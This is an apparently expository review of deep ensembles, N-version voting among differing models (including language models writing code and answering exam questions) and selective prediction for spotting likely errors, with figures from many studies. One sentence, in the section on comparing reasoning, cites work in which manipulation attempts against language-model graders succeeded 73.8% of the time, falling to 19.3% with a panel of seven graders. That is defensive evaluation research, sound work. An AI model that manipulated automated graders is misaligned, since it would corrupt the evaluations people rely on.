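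Abe and colleagues ran a broader test with 137 networks of 32 designs for one image dataset, 78 networks for another, and new ensembles of four. Among single networks, accuracy on familiar images closely predicts accuracy on unfamiliar ones, and the results lie near a straight line. Ensembles fell on the same line, so their advantage on unfamiliar images was what their higher accuracy on familiar images would predict. The coefficients of the lines fitted to ensembles and to single networks differed by at most 1%. The result also held for log loss, the Brier score and a measure of calibration.

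Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks that were equally good on familiar data. They did not argue that any larger network would perform as well as an ensemble, so their findings are compatible with those of Ovadia and colleagues, who doubled the number of filters in their networks and found no improvement under medium or strong shifts. Abe and colleagues also noted that a single network that matches an ensemble can be hard to train. They still considered ensembling a dependable way to improve a model, but warned against assuming that it solves the robustness problems of single networks.

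### Calibration under realistic shifts

Most of these experiments used small photographs or artificial distortions. The study of real shifts by Roschewitz and colleagues covered eight tasks, including mammograms, chest X-rays and tissue slides, and also tested ensembles. Each ensemble combined three networks drawn at random from a pool of several designs, so its members were more varied than those of a strict deep ensemble. The ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their individual members, whichever other calibration method the researchers used.

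Calibrating each member before averaging gave lower calibration error on shifted data than calibrating the finished ensemble, but the reverse was often true on familiar data. The effect of averaging on confidence may explain this. An ensemble's confidence in its top answer can never exceed the average confidence of its members, and it is lower when members favour different answers. Networks are usually overconfident on shifted data, so averaging helps correct them. On familiar data, averaging well-calibrated members may produce an underconfident ensemble. Similarly, when Roschewitz and colleagues added unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration data, single networks became better calibrated under shift, but ensembles often became worse.

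The best results came from ensembles built from foundation models, large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to a task. These ensembles were far better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and a separate test indicated that the benefit came from the earlier training, not the size of the networks. A hospital with money for only one improvement might therefore gain more from a better starting model than from extra copies of a weaker one.

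### How far reliability falls

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) measured the drop in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on ordinary photographs and on the most heavily corrupted versions. Besides a full deep ensemble, they tested two methods that need fewer computing resources. Dropout runs one network several times, switching off random parts each time. BatchEnsemble stores one set of weights for all members and gives each member only a few numbers of its own.

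| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 55.8% | 0.034 | 0.323 |
| Dropout | 93.6% | 57.8% | 0.021 | 0.251 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 57.5% | 0.007 | 0.206 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 54.7% | 0.032 | 0.308 |

The deep ensemble was almost perfectly calibrated on ordinary photographs, but its calibration error was about thirty times as high on corrupted ones. If all of that error was overconfidence, the ensemble's average confidence was about 78% and its accuracy was 57.5%. The single network's average confidence was about 88% and its accuracy was 55.8%. The gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller for the ensemble, at about 20 percentage points compared with 32, but still large.

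The accuracy figures also show how many failures the members share. The single network was wrong on 5.9% of ordinary photographs and the ensemble on 4.8%. If three networks had each failed independently on 5.9% of the photographs, a two-out-of-three vote would have failed on about 1.0%. On corrupted images, the ensemble lowered the failure rate only from 44.2% to 42.5%, but a vote of three independent networks, each with a 44.2% failure rate, would still have failed on about 41%.

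### The cheaper substitute

BatchEnsemble was an attempt to get the benefits of an ensemble while storing little more than a single network does. Each layer has a shared table of weights *W*, and member *i* has two short lists of numbers, *r*<sub>i</sub> and *s*<sub>i</sub>. The member multiplies the weight in row *a* and column *b* by the *a*-th number of *r*<sub>i</sub> and the *b*-th number of *s*<sub>i</sub>. For a layer with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, four separate networks need four million weights, while four BatchEnsemble members need 1,008,000 numbers. Sharing the table limits how much the members can differ, because each member can only rescale whole rows and columns.

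In the experiments by Zamyatin and colleagues, BatchEnsemble behaved much like a single network. On corrupted photographs, its members' disagreement was 0.008 on an entropy-based scale, compared with 0.176 for the deep ensemble. In a small four-member version trained on handwritten digits, the members had nearly identical weights and almost never gave different answers, even on unfamiliar inputs.

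The inventors of BatchEnsemble had reported better results with larger networks and longer training, and Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the discrepancy to those differences. The type of data may matter too. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) found that the method matched deep ensembles on tabular data and time series. In one test, on California housing data, the researchers withheld from training the cases with the lowest and highest 2.5% of values on two important features, then tested the models on those cases. The typical error of a single network rose from about 0.10 to 0.54, but that of both kinds of ensemble rose only to about 0.18.

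This benefit is much larger than any in the image experiments. The deep ensemble's squared error on the withheld cases was about 0.03, and the disagreement between its members was about 0.39. By the formula for squared error, the members' own squared errors must have averaged roughly 0.42. The networks made large errors outside the range of their training data, but in different directions, so most of the error cancelled. On a second dataset, about diabetes, the same procedure hardly changed any model's error or disagreement.

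### When the members learn the same function

Ensembling has helped graph neural networks less than image networks. Graph neural networks work on items joined by links, such as the atoms of a molecule or the junctions of a road network. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, trained ensembles of five on eight datasets of this kind. In well-known image experiments, an ensemble assigns about 20% more likelihood to the observed answers than a single network does. In the graph classification tasks, the gain was below 1%. In tasks that required predicting a number, it was typically about 5% and at most 14%. Under a deliberate distribution shift it stayed below 3%, and ensembles of ten did no better than ensembles of five.

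One task was to estimate traffic speeds on roads without sensors. The ensemble's log loss was 2.39 (lower is better), and a single network's was 2.51. A trivial method that made the same prediction for every road, with the same wide margin of error, scored 1.37. The ensemble predicted speeds more accurately than the trivial method, but it was so overconfident that its log loss was worse. A statistical model whose uncertainty grew with distance from the sensors scored 0.98.

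Vieira and colleagues also averaged the members' weights to make a single network. It generally performed worse than an individual member, which suggests that the members' weights really were different. The members still made nearly the same predictions, so a developer cannot infer from different weights that networks will fail on different cases.

The likely cause is the way these networks compute. Each layer mixes the information at a point with information from its neighbours, which makes predictions at neighbouring points similar. All members also fit the known answers at the training points. Their disagreement is therefore close to zero at those points and can grow only slowly from one neighbour to the next. When the members fit the training answers exactly, Vieira and colleagues prove that

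total disagreement ≤ (ρ − *E*<sub>min</sub>)/λ

Here ρ is a limit on how much a member's predictions vary between neighbours, on average over training runs. *E*<sub>min</sub> is the least variation predictions can have while fitting the training answers, and λ is small if some points have only weak connections to the training points. The numerator is the variation left for disagreement once the networks have fitted the data. The bound applies to predictions about individual points in a graph, so it does not explain the small gains on whole molecules.

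### Who gains from an ensemble?

Two studies of deep ensembles reached opposite conclusions about which groups of people benefit most. Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023), in *FAIR-Ensemble*, found that the worst-served groups gained most. In one experiment, they trained networks to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Only about 1% of the training pictures showed blond men. An ensemble of 20 networks raised average accuracy from 92.0% to 94.0%. It raised accuracy on the under-represented group from 9.4% to 21.8%, but still misclassified nearly four in five of the group's members.

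Ko and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary image classes. With one network design, accuracy on the ten hardest classes of a 100-class dataset rose from 50.7% to 58.3%, while on the ten easiest it rose from 92.4% to 93.5%. Average accuracy levelled off after four or five members, but accuracy on the hardest classes kept improving up to 50 members. Choosing an ensemble's size by average accuracy could therefore leave it too small for the people the model serves worst.

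In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) examined 15 combinations of task and group in photographs of faces and chest X-rays. They found that ensembles often helped the already advantaged group more. In the clearest case, the networks judged from a photograph whether somebody was at least 40. An ensemble of ten raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, but the share of people aged 40 or over whom it correctly identified rose only among men, which widened the gap between men and women by 1.7 points. The effects were smaller for chest X-rays, where the corresponding gap widened by 0.8 points between age groups and hardly changed between the sexes. In a few of the face tasks, the ensemble was fairer than a single network.

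Disagreement between networks can account for both sets of results. Ko and colleagues found that pairs of networks disagreed much more often on the hard classes, so averaging had more error to cancel there. Schweighofer and colleagues found large differences in disagreement between groups wherever the gains were unequal. They also deliberately produced unequal gains using pictures of shirts and T-shirts. Each input contained two pictures of the same type of garment, which were different for one artificial group and identical for the other. Networks could rely on either picture in the first group, so they disagreed more there, and only that group gained from the ensemble.

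Schweighofer and colleagues undid the harm by setting a separate decision threshold for each group. In the age task, this returned the gap to the level of a single network without losing the ensemble's extra accuracy. The method requires information about which group each person belongs to, which a hospital or company may not have or be allowed to use.

### What the extra copies cost

Five networks of the same design need about five times the computation and memory of one, for both training and use. The networks do not depend on each other, so they can run at the same time on separate machines. This keeps the delay short but does not reduce the total computation. The extra computation may be easier to accommodate in a service that reads scans overnight than in a car whose computer has to process every camera image within a fraction of a second.

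Developers can reduce training by deriving several ensemble members from one starting network, but those members tend to make the same mistakes. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf, 2025) compared members taken from a single basin, a region of similar weights within which the error stays low, with members trained from different random starts. With one common network design, pairs from the same basin gave the same wrong answer on 19.7% of images, compared with 10.5% for pairs from different starts. The ensemble's accuracy was 72.2% with the same basin and 78.2% with different starts. The paper also cites earlier work in which two networks that continued training from the same pretrained weights ended in the same basin. Several adapted copies of one foundation model may therefore give less protection than the same number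 of independently trained models.

Whether separate training runs are worth the money depends on how much the ensemble's members disagree on the data that matters. For graph networks, Vieira and colleagues consider the cost hard to justify. They suggest training several networks and keeping only the one that does best on held-out data, which might retain most of the benefit at the running cost of a single network. For image models, the fair comparison is between an ensemble and one larger network with the same computing budget. Developers can test both on data from a hospital, scanner or road excluded from training, and measure how often the ensemble's members make the same mistake.

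## Does voting among different models do better?

Networks that differ only in their random starting points make many of the same mistakes, so developers who want more protection combine models that differ in other ways. This approach is called N-version machine learning, the counterpart of the N-version programming that Knight and Leveson tested. A vote among different models usually gains more than a vote among copies of one model, but it often fails to beat the best single model in the group because the models still share many failures and the weaker ones also vote.

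### How versions differ and how they vote

Versions can differ in design, training data, input or developer, and each difference removes some shared causes of failure but leaves others. Two models with different designs still learn from the same wrong labels if they are trained on the same pictures. A system with several cameras feeding one network is still limited by what that network can recognise, and language models from rival companies may have learned from much of the same text.

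*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) compares the usual ways of combining models' outputs. A majority vote outputs the answer that more than half of the models give, or nothing if there isn't one. A weighted vote counts some models more than others. A soft vote adds up the models' probabilities for each answer, which gives the same result as the averaging in a deep ensemble. A weighted soft vote first multiplies each model's probabilities by that model's weight.

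A soft vote can go against the majority when one high-confidence model outweighs two low-confidence ones, which is useful only if that model's confidence is well calibrated.

### The limits on any vote

Suppose that at least one of three models is right on 97 of 100 cases, and that all three are right on 80. On the three cases that every model gets wrong, a rule that picks one of their answers must be wrong too. On the 80 cases that they all get right, any rule that accepts a unanimous answer is right. The choice of rule therefore matters only for the other 17 cases:

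share all versions get right ≤ accuracy of the vote ≤ share at least one version gets right

In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) call the upper limit "coverage" and the lower limit "certainty", although "coverage" has another meaning in selective prediction. If three versions fail independently on 5% of cases each, the lower limit is 85.7%, the upper limit is 99.99%, and a majority vote is right on 99.3% of cases. If they always fail on the same 5%, both limits are 95% and the voting rule makes no difference.

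Soft voting can exceed the upper limit because it can choose an answer that no model ranked first. If one model gives three options probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the second option has the highest total.

A vote may fall well short of a high upper limit because the voting rule has no information about which version is right. Weak members can make a vote worse than its best member even when failures are independent. If one model fails on 2% of cases and two others fail on 15% each, a majority vote of the three fails on 2.8%.

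### Several detectors or several cameras

Nagao and Machida tested these ideas on object detection, in which a model must find and label each object in an image. They drove a simulated car through one town in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and recorded 2,000 images from each of five forward-facing cameras. One group of systems gave the centre camera's image to up to five detectors of different designs. The other gave images from up to five cameras to a single detector, YOLOv8n.

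The researchers calculated the two limits over real objects and false detections together. They counted a version as right about a real object if it found the object, and right about another version's false detection if it did not report the same thing. One of their rules for combining outputs kept any detection that at least half of the versions had reported. They scored the combined output by mean average precision (mAP), a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed objects and false detections. mAP is on a different scale from the two limits.

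| Versions | Detectors: at least one right | Detectors: all right | Detectors: mAP | Cameras: at least one right | Cameras: all right | Cameras: mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.522 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.522 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.725 | 0.580 | 0.845 | 0.767 | 0.436 |
| 3 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.560 | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.402 |
| 4 | 0.950 | 0.667 | 0.609 | 0.886 | 0.704 | 0.394 |
| 5 | 0.956 | 0.628 | 0.559 | 0.903 | 0.687 | 0.374 |

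Going from one detector to five reduced the share of errors common to all versions from 19.4% to 4.4%, but voting benefited little from this. The best single detector, RetinaNet, had an mAP of 0.588. Four detectors together beat it narrowly, and five did worse. The fifth detector was the weakest, with an mAP of 0.427. Adding it also made the voting rule stricter, because half of four detectors is two, but half of five rounds up to three.

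Extra cameras lowered mAP at every step. The researchers scored every camera against the objects visible from the centre one, and the same detector reached only 0.206 to 0.394 on the other four cameras. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about systems that correct for the cameras' different positions before combining their detections.

Nagao and Machida then added two more YOLO detectors and tested all 35 possible groups of three. The three YOLO versions shared 13.1% of errors, compared with 5.4% for the most varied group. But the most varied group had an mAP of 0.557 under the same voting rule, which is below RetinaNet alone. The highest mAP for any group of three, under any voting rule they tried, was 0.593. They advise choosing a third detector that is rarely right on the same objects as the first two. This can favor inaccurate detectors as well as different ones, because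 a detector that is rarely right will rarely be right on the same objects as the others.

### Traffic signs and weighted votes

The traffic-sign study by Gao and colleagues had better results, mainly because it weighted the networks' votes. They trained three networks of different designs on the same German traffic signs, then used half of the 12,630 test images to set the weights and the other half for evaluation. They penalized every possible confusion according to its danger, with 10 points for a severe error such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80, 1 for a minor error and 0 for a harmless one. Each network's weight was inversely proportional to its average penalty.

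| System | Accuracy | Severe errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17% | 45 | 155 |
| VGG16 | 97.37% | 20 | 62 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13% | 17 | 27 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 |
| Soft vote | 98.32% | 14 | 47 |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.40% | 11 | 24 |

If the three networks had failed independently at these rates, a majority vote would have been wrong on about 0.3% of signs. It was actually wrong on 2.1%, slightly more often than EfficientNetB0 alone. The weighted soft vote classified about 17 more of the 6,315 images correctly than EfficientNetB0 did. It made six fewer severe errors than EfficientNetB0 on the original split, but only two fewer on a new random split of the same data, where it also made three more minor errors.

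Weights can also remove the redundancy. EfficientNetB0 had a weight of 0.573, more than the other two networks combined, so they could never outvote it in an ordinary weighted vote. On the new split, the weighted vote had exactly the same accuracy and error counts as EfficientNetB0 alone.

Gao and colleagues also altered the images slightly to cause errors. When they used the stronger of their two attack methods at its milder setting, the best single network was right on 56.8% of signs and the weighted soft vote on 62.2%. The weighted soft vote made 48 severe errors, compared with 118 for EfficientNetB0. The plain majority vote made 338, probably because it defaulted to AlexNet's answer whenever all three networks disagreed. The researchers compare voting with AlexNet alone, the weakest of the three, which makes the benefit of voting look larger.

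### Programs from twelve language models

Language models have greatly reduced the cost of producing many versions of a program, which used to be the main obstacle to N-version programming. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such versions fail independently. The researchers started with 1,651 programming-contest problems and removed those that were too easy, too hard or too short, along with a few that allowed several right answers, which left 224. Twelve models then wrote programs for each problem in five languages (Python, C++, Java, C and Rust), using three styles of prompt and five samples per combination, for a total of 900 programs per problem.

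Each problem had ten ordinary tests and, on average, about 21 edge-case tests, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. The researchers also set aside three basic tests to screen the programs, much as Knight and Leveson had used acceptance tests, and 40.8% of the programs failed.

If program *i* fails *F*<sub>i</sub> of *T* tests and program *j* fails *F*<sub>j</sub>, they would share *F*<sub>i</sub>*F*<sub>j</sub>/*T* failures on average by chance. Nogueira and colleagues measured how many standard deviations the actual number was above this average. For example, two programs that each fail four of ten tests would share 1.6 failures on average. If they fail the same four, the actual number is 3 standard deviations above that.

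The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance on ordinary tests, and 72% did on edge cases. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures coincide more on difficult inputs, but the scores exaggerate the difference because they also rise with the number of tests. Two programs with identical failures score 3 on ten tests and about 4.4 on 21, so much of the increase may come from having more edge-case tests.

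The researchers then simulated majority votes. They counted a system as reliable on a problem only if the vote passed every test. To measure how much of the possible benefit a vote achieved, they divided its actual gain by the gain that independent failures would have brought:

effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability under independence − average reliability of its members)

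Suppose the members have an average reliability of 0.80 and voting would raise it to 0.90 if their errors were independent. If the vote actually reaches 0.84, it achieves 0.04 of the possible 0.10 gain, so its effectiveness is 0.4. In the experiment, the average program had a reliability of 0.88. Voting among three versions raised this to 0.90, with an effectiveness of 0.43, and voting among five raised it to 0.91, with an effectiveness of 0.44. Five versions with independent errors would therefore have reached about 0.95.

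| Versions drawn from | Effectiveness, three versions | Effectiveness, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

All twelve models gained more from voting with a different model than with further copies of themselves. The most effective pairing was GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had an effectiveness of 0.69 with five versions. One pairing of two weak models had a negative effectiveness, meaning that voting made it less reliable than its average member. The most reliable pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, had a reliability of 0.97, but GPT-OSS alone had 0.98. Nogueira and colleagues advise developers to test the best single model before paying for several.

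Their baseline is demanding because it treats every test for a problem as equally difficult. By Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning, separately written programs may therefore never reach an effectiveness of 1.

The researchers also examined about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. In one problem, most of the 34 faulty programs had the same underlying fault, although their 16 different patterns of failed tests made them look diverse. The task was to work out how values on a grid connect, and these programs relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions instead of the layout. On other problems the failures were clearly identical, for example when programs used a method too slow for large inputs. Of the 254 programs with that fault, 209 came from four models, and the strongest models avoided it.

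The study did not include the largest models of its time, so the reliability figures probably understate what current systems can do. Nogueira and colleagues also argue that contest problems favour independence because their specifications are unusually clear.

### The same wrong answer

Voting works worst when models give the same wrong answer, because if their wrong answers differ, the right one can still get the most votes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used published answers from two leaderboards, one with 71 language models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions and the other with 349 models answering 12,032. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time in the smaller group and 42% in the larger one, compared with 33% and 13% if they had picked among the wrong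 options at random.

Models agreed more on wrong answers when they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. More surprisingly, more accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when their companies and designs differed. According to the statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to the smaller group, when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they give the same answer about 60% of the time. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74%.

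Accurate models still make fewer errors in total. The cause of the pattern is uncertain. As models improve, the questions they still get wrong may increasingly be those with one very tempting wrong option or those where the answer key is wrong. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, which seems to point the other way. But they measured whether programs failed the same tests, not whether the programs produced the same wrong output, and many of the weaker models' shared failures were crude mistakes that the stronger models avoided.

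Shared errors also matter when separate organisations use different models. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants, and each interviewed its top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the models' agreement is justified, because sound rankings would also agree on who is unsuitable. But an applicant whom the models misjudge in the same way gains little from applying to more firms.

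Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested a vote among more recent models. They gave 15 models without internet access 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, and a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If the models had failed independently, the vote would have been right on about 98% of questions, and all 15 models would have been right together on about 1%. In fact, all 15 were right on 31.1%.

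Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that majority voting does not help. The vote scored almost ten percentage points above the 15 models' average of about 0.75 and beat 11 of them. Voting would help a user who did not know which model was best, but a user who had already tested the models would do better with any of the top four.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the group "knows" the answer and that voting fails to extract it. But if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. With so many voters and so few options, this upper limit is almost no evidence of what the group knows.

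Flaws in the test caused a few of the shared failures. Two of the ten hardest questions were about a document the models had not received, a third was about a ruling that was probably too recent to be in their training data, and a fourth had an answer option that contradicted itself.

### Choosing complementary models

If failures were independent, the best group of five models would simply be the five most accurate. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove this for yes-or-no questions and then show how shared failures change the choice. They assume that each model's error depends on a hidden score with two parts, one common to all models, such as the difficulty of the question, and one specific to the model. If every model has the same error rate *ε*, and the common part accounts for a share *ρ* of the score's variance, then the error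 rate of even the best combination of infinitely many models is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*ε*)/√*ρ*)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. On medical questions, the researchers estimated an average *ρ* of 0.55. At that level, models that are each wrong 20% of the time could not get below 12.8% together, however many there were. If *ρ* were 0.9, the floor would be about 19%.

Their method for choosing a group starts with the most accurate model. It then repeatedly adds the model whose answers provide the most information about the right answer, given the answers of the models already chosen. To combine the answers, the system looks up which conclusion was most often right when the models gave that pattern of answers in earlier data.

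Turkmen and colleagues tested this with 12 language models on 8,366 true-or-false statements made from medical exam questions. The four most accurate models were all from OpenAI, and errors were more closely correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families. The new method chose two OpenAI models and one from each of three other companies. Together, these five had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models and about 16.9% for the best single model. Combining the five most accurate models was therefore no better than using the best one alone, while the new method's group lowered the error rate by about half a percentage point but needed five times as many queries.

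Choosing models mainly for their differences worked less well. A method that avoided models with similar answers quickly picked some of the weakest ones, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. Larger groups could also do worse. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the chosen group's error rate was 14.1% with six models but 17.1% with all 13. Thirteen models can give 8,192 different patterns of yes-or-no answers, and the researchers had only 8,000 statements from which to learn what each pattern meant.

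### Comparing reasons instead of counting votes

Counting equal votes cannot recover the right answer when it is in the minority, but comparing the models' reasoning might. Yang and colleagues built a system that breaks each model's reasoning into steps and merges the matching steps to form a tree. Wherever the tree branches, another language model reads the steps just after the split and chooses the better-supported branch. The researchers trained this model not to favour a branch merely because more of the original models had taken it.

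Across four benchmarks and four ways of organising the models, the method was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. When the majority was wrong but at least one model had the right answer, the method chose the right answer in 65% of cases on a set of school mathematics problems and 82% on a set of competition problems. An untrained referee that judged the answers without the tree was usually no better than a majority vote. All the models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and mathematics suits the method because a reader can check each step. The referee is also a language model, so it may miss the same errors as the models it judges.

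Kim and colleagues found this problem in a simple form of automatic grading, where one language model's answers serve as the answer key for others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers correct when it had made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the same company as the grader. Panels of graders can be harder to manipulate. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, reports that replacing a single grader with a panel of seven different models cut the success rate of manipulation attempts from 73.8% to 19.3%. That single grader was the most easily manipulated in the study, so part of the improvement may come from adding models that are harder to manipulate.

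According to Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, instead turns a single language model into a virtual panel of clinicians that can ask questions, order tests, check costs and review its own reasoning before it gives a diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) adds that the panel's members have distinct roles and that the system also combines several responses from the model. Different roles may prompt the model to consider more possibilities, but they cannot give it medical knowledge it lacks.

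In October 2026 *Science* published a study in which the system diagnosed simulated patients step by step. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) puts its accuracy on very hard cases at 83%, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The physicians were generalists, whereas a hospital would normally bring in specialists for the hardest cases.

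Comparisons with physicians do not show how much the panel contributes and how much the underlying model does. Microsoft reported in 2025 that the panel improved the diagnostic performance of every model it tested, and *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* found that the panel also cut the estimated cost of care by more than half compared with the same kind of models used alone. But Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the results depend heavily on which model is used and that the panel's gains were limited in emergency cases. The system still beat the physicians by 33 percentage points on those cases, so most of that lead probably came from the model. Microsoft plans to compare the system's recommendations with those of doctors at a Boston hospital. Running the same model there without the panel would show how much the panel adds.

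## Can a system recognise its own likely errors and hold back?

Any combination of models will still give some wrong answers. Selective prediction limits the harm by handing off the most doubtful cases, usually to a person. A threshold sets how many answers the system withholds, but these will be the wrong answers only if the score used to rank them is a good guide to which answers are likely to be wrong.

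### Errors avoided, correct answers withheld

Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong. When the developer sorts the scans by the model's confidence, the 100 scans with the lowest confidence contain 50 errors, the next 100 contain 20, the next 300 contain 25 and the top 500 contain 5.

| Scans answered (coverage) | Errors among them | Error rate | Errors avoided | Correct answers withheld |
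|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (100%) | 100 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 900 (90%) | 50 | 5.6% | 50 | 50 |
| 800 (80%) | 30 | 3.8% | 70 | 130 |
| 500 (50%) | 5 | 1% | 95 | 405 |

In its first 100 abstentions, the system withholds one correct answer for every error it avoids. As coverage falls from 80% to 50%, it withholds 11 correct answers for each additional error it avoids.

Researchers plot the error rate against coverage, the share of inputs the system answers, as a risk-coverage curve. If a model is wrong on about 10% of all inputs, a perfect confidence score would bring the error rate to zero at 90% coverage, and a useless score would leave it at about 10% however much the system abstained. The area under the curve (AURC) is roughly the average error rate over all abstention thresholds, so lower values are better.

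The curve describes only the cases the system answers. A person must decide the rest, so the error rate of the whole service also depends on how well that person does. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), for instance, clinicians still missed cases at a higher rate than normal even though the system had withheld its inaccurate predictions.

### Confidence, disagreement and unfamiliarity

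The simplest score is the model's confidence in its top answer. It does not have to be well calibrated to rank cases. If a model overstates its confidence by ten percentage points on every case, the ranking stays the same.

An ensemble adds another possible score, the disagreement between its members. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs ignore the answer and measure how far the input lies from the training data. A common detector takes the list of features *z* that a network computes from an image and compares it with the average μ over the training images:

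distance² = (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)

Here Σ describes how the features vary, individually and together, across the training images. With a single feature, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average.

*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) compared these scores on segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or tumour in a scan. It used five collections of 3D scans and one of 2D brain images. Most test sets included a shift, such as scans from new hospitals or other makers' scanners. The usual measure of segmentation quality is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by the sum of their sizes. It is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that do not overlap.

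Their best failure signal overall across the datasets was the agreement among an ensemble's five networks. Each network outlined the structure, and the researchers averaged the Dice scores of all ten pairs of outlines. Low overlap meant a probable failure. On the kidney-tumour and COVID-19 scans, this score's AURC was more than 0.1 lower than that of a single network's average confidence, although part of that difference came from the ensemble's better outlines. A version that used dropout instead of five networks needed less computation and ranked a close second.

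The detector of unfamiliar inputs was the best method on most datasets for telling shifted scans from ordinary ones, but it was not among the best at finding bad outlines. The model may outline most scans from a new hospital well, even though all of them are unfamiliar, and it may fail on a difficult scan from its own hospital.

A developer can also train a small network to decide when to abstain. In *DEGRE*, Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues did this for twelve sets of medical images, using held-out cases to teach the network when an ensemble was wrong. On one set of chest X-rays, the network withheld 4.3% of a five-member ensemble's answers, and 99.75% of the rest were right. An ordinary confidence threshold withheld 9.5% to reach practically the same accuracy. On six of the image sets, one detector of unfamiliar inputs withheld between 93% and 100% of answers, which would leave too few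 for the system to be useful.

These results show little about disagreement, although the paper lists it as one of the network's two inputs. That input is actually the entropy of the averaged prediction, which measures how evenly the prediction is spread over the possible answers. Because it depends only on the average, it does not show whether the ensemble's networks agree. On yes-or-no questions, it is only a rescaled version of the ensemble's confidence.

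### Errors that every member shares

Real disagreement also has a blind spot. If member *i* makes an error of *b* + *v*<sub>i</sub>, where *b* is the part that all members share, then two members' outputs differ by

(*b* + *v*<sub>i</sub>) − (*b* + *v*<sub>j</sub>) = *v*<sub>i</sub> − *v*<sub>j</sub>

A score based on disagreement between networks cannot detect an error they all share, however large it is. Zenk and colleagues give an example from the kidney-tumour scans, in which every network outlined masses outside the kidneys and a kidney that the reference outline did not include. The networks agreed closely, so the score did not flag the error. The scan came from a familiar source, because the test set was a random sample of the same collection as the training set. By contrast, some prostate scans showed a coil inside the body that was absent from the training scans. The networks failed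 badly on these scans, but in different ways, so the failures were often detectable.

*IMPACT-Seg* (Hémon, Boussot and colleagues, November 2026) tested disagreement on a much larger range of anatomy. The researchers trained networks to outline 126 structures for radiotherapy planning, then tested failure detection on 247 CT and 253 MRI scans from collections they had not used for training. They counted an outline as a failure if its Dice score against the reference was below 0.7. They measured disagreement at each point in the scan as the share of five models that did not vote for the most common label, then averaged it over the outlined structure.

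They measured detection by AUROC, the same area under the curve used in the mammography studies. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 means that every failure scores higher than every success. The "2.5D" network in the table takes five neighbouring slices at a time as input, and the 3D network takes a block of the scan.

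| Warning signal | CT, 2.5D | CT, 3D | MRI, 2.5D | MRI, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among five models | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Disagreement between the 2.5D and 3D networks | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
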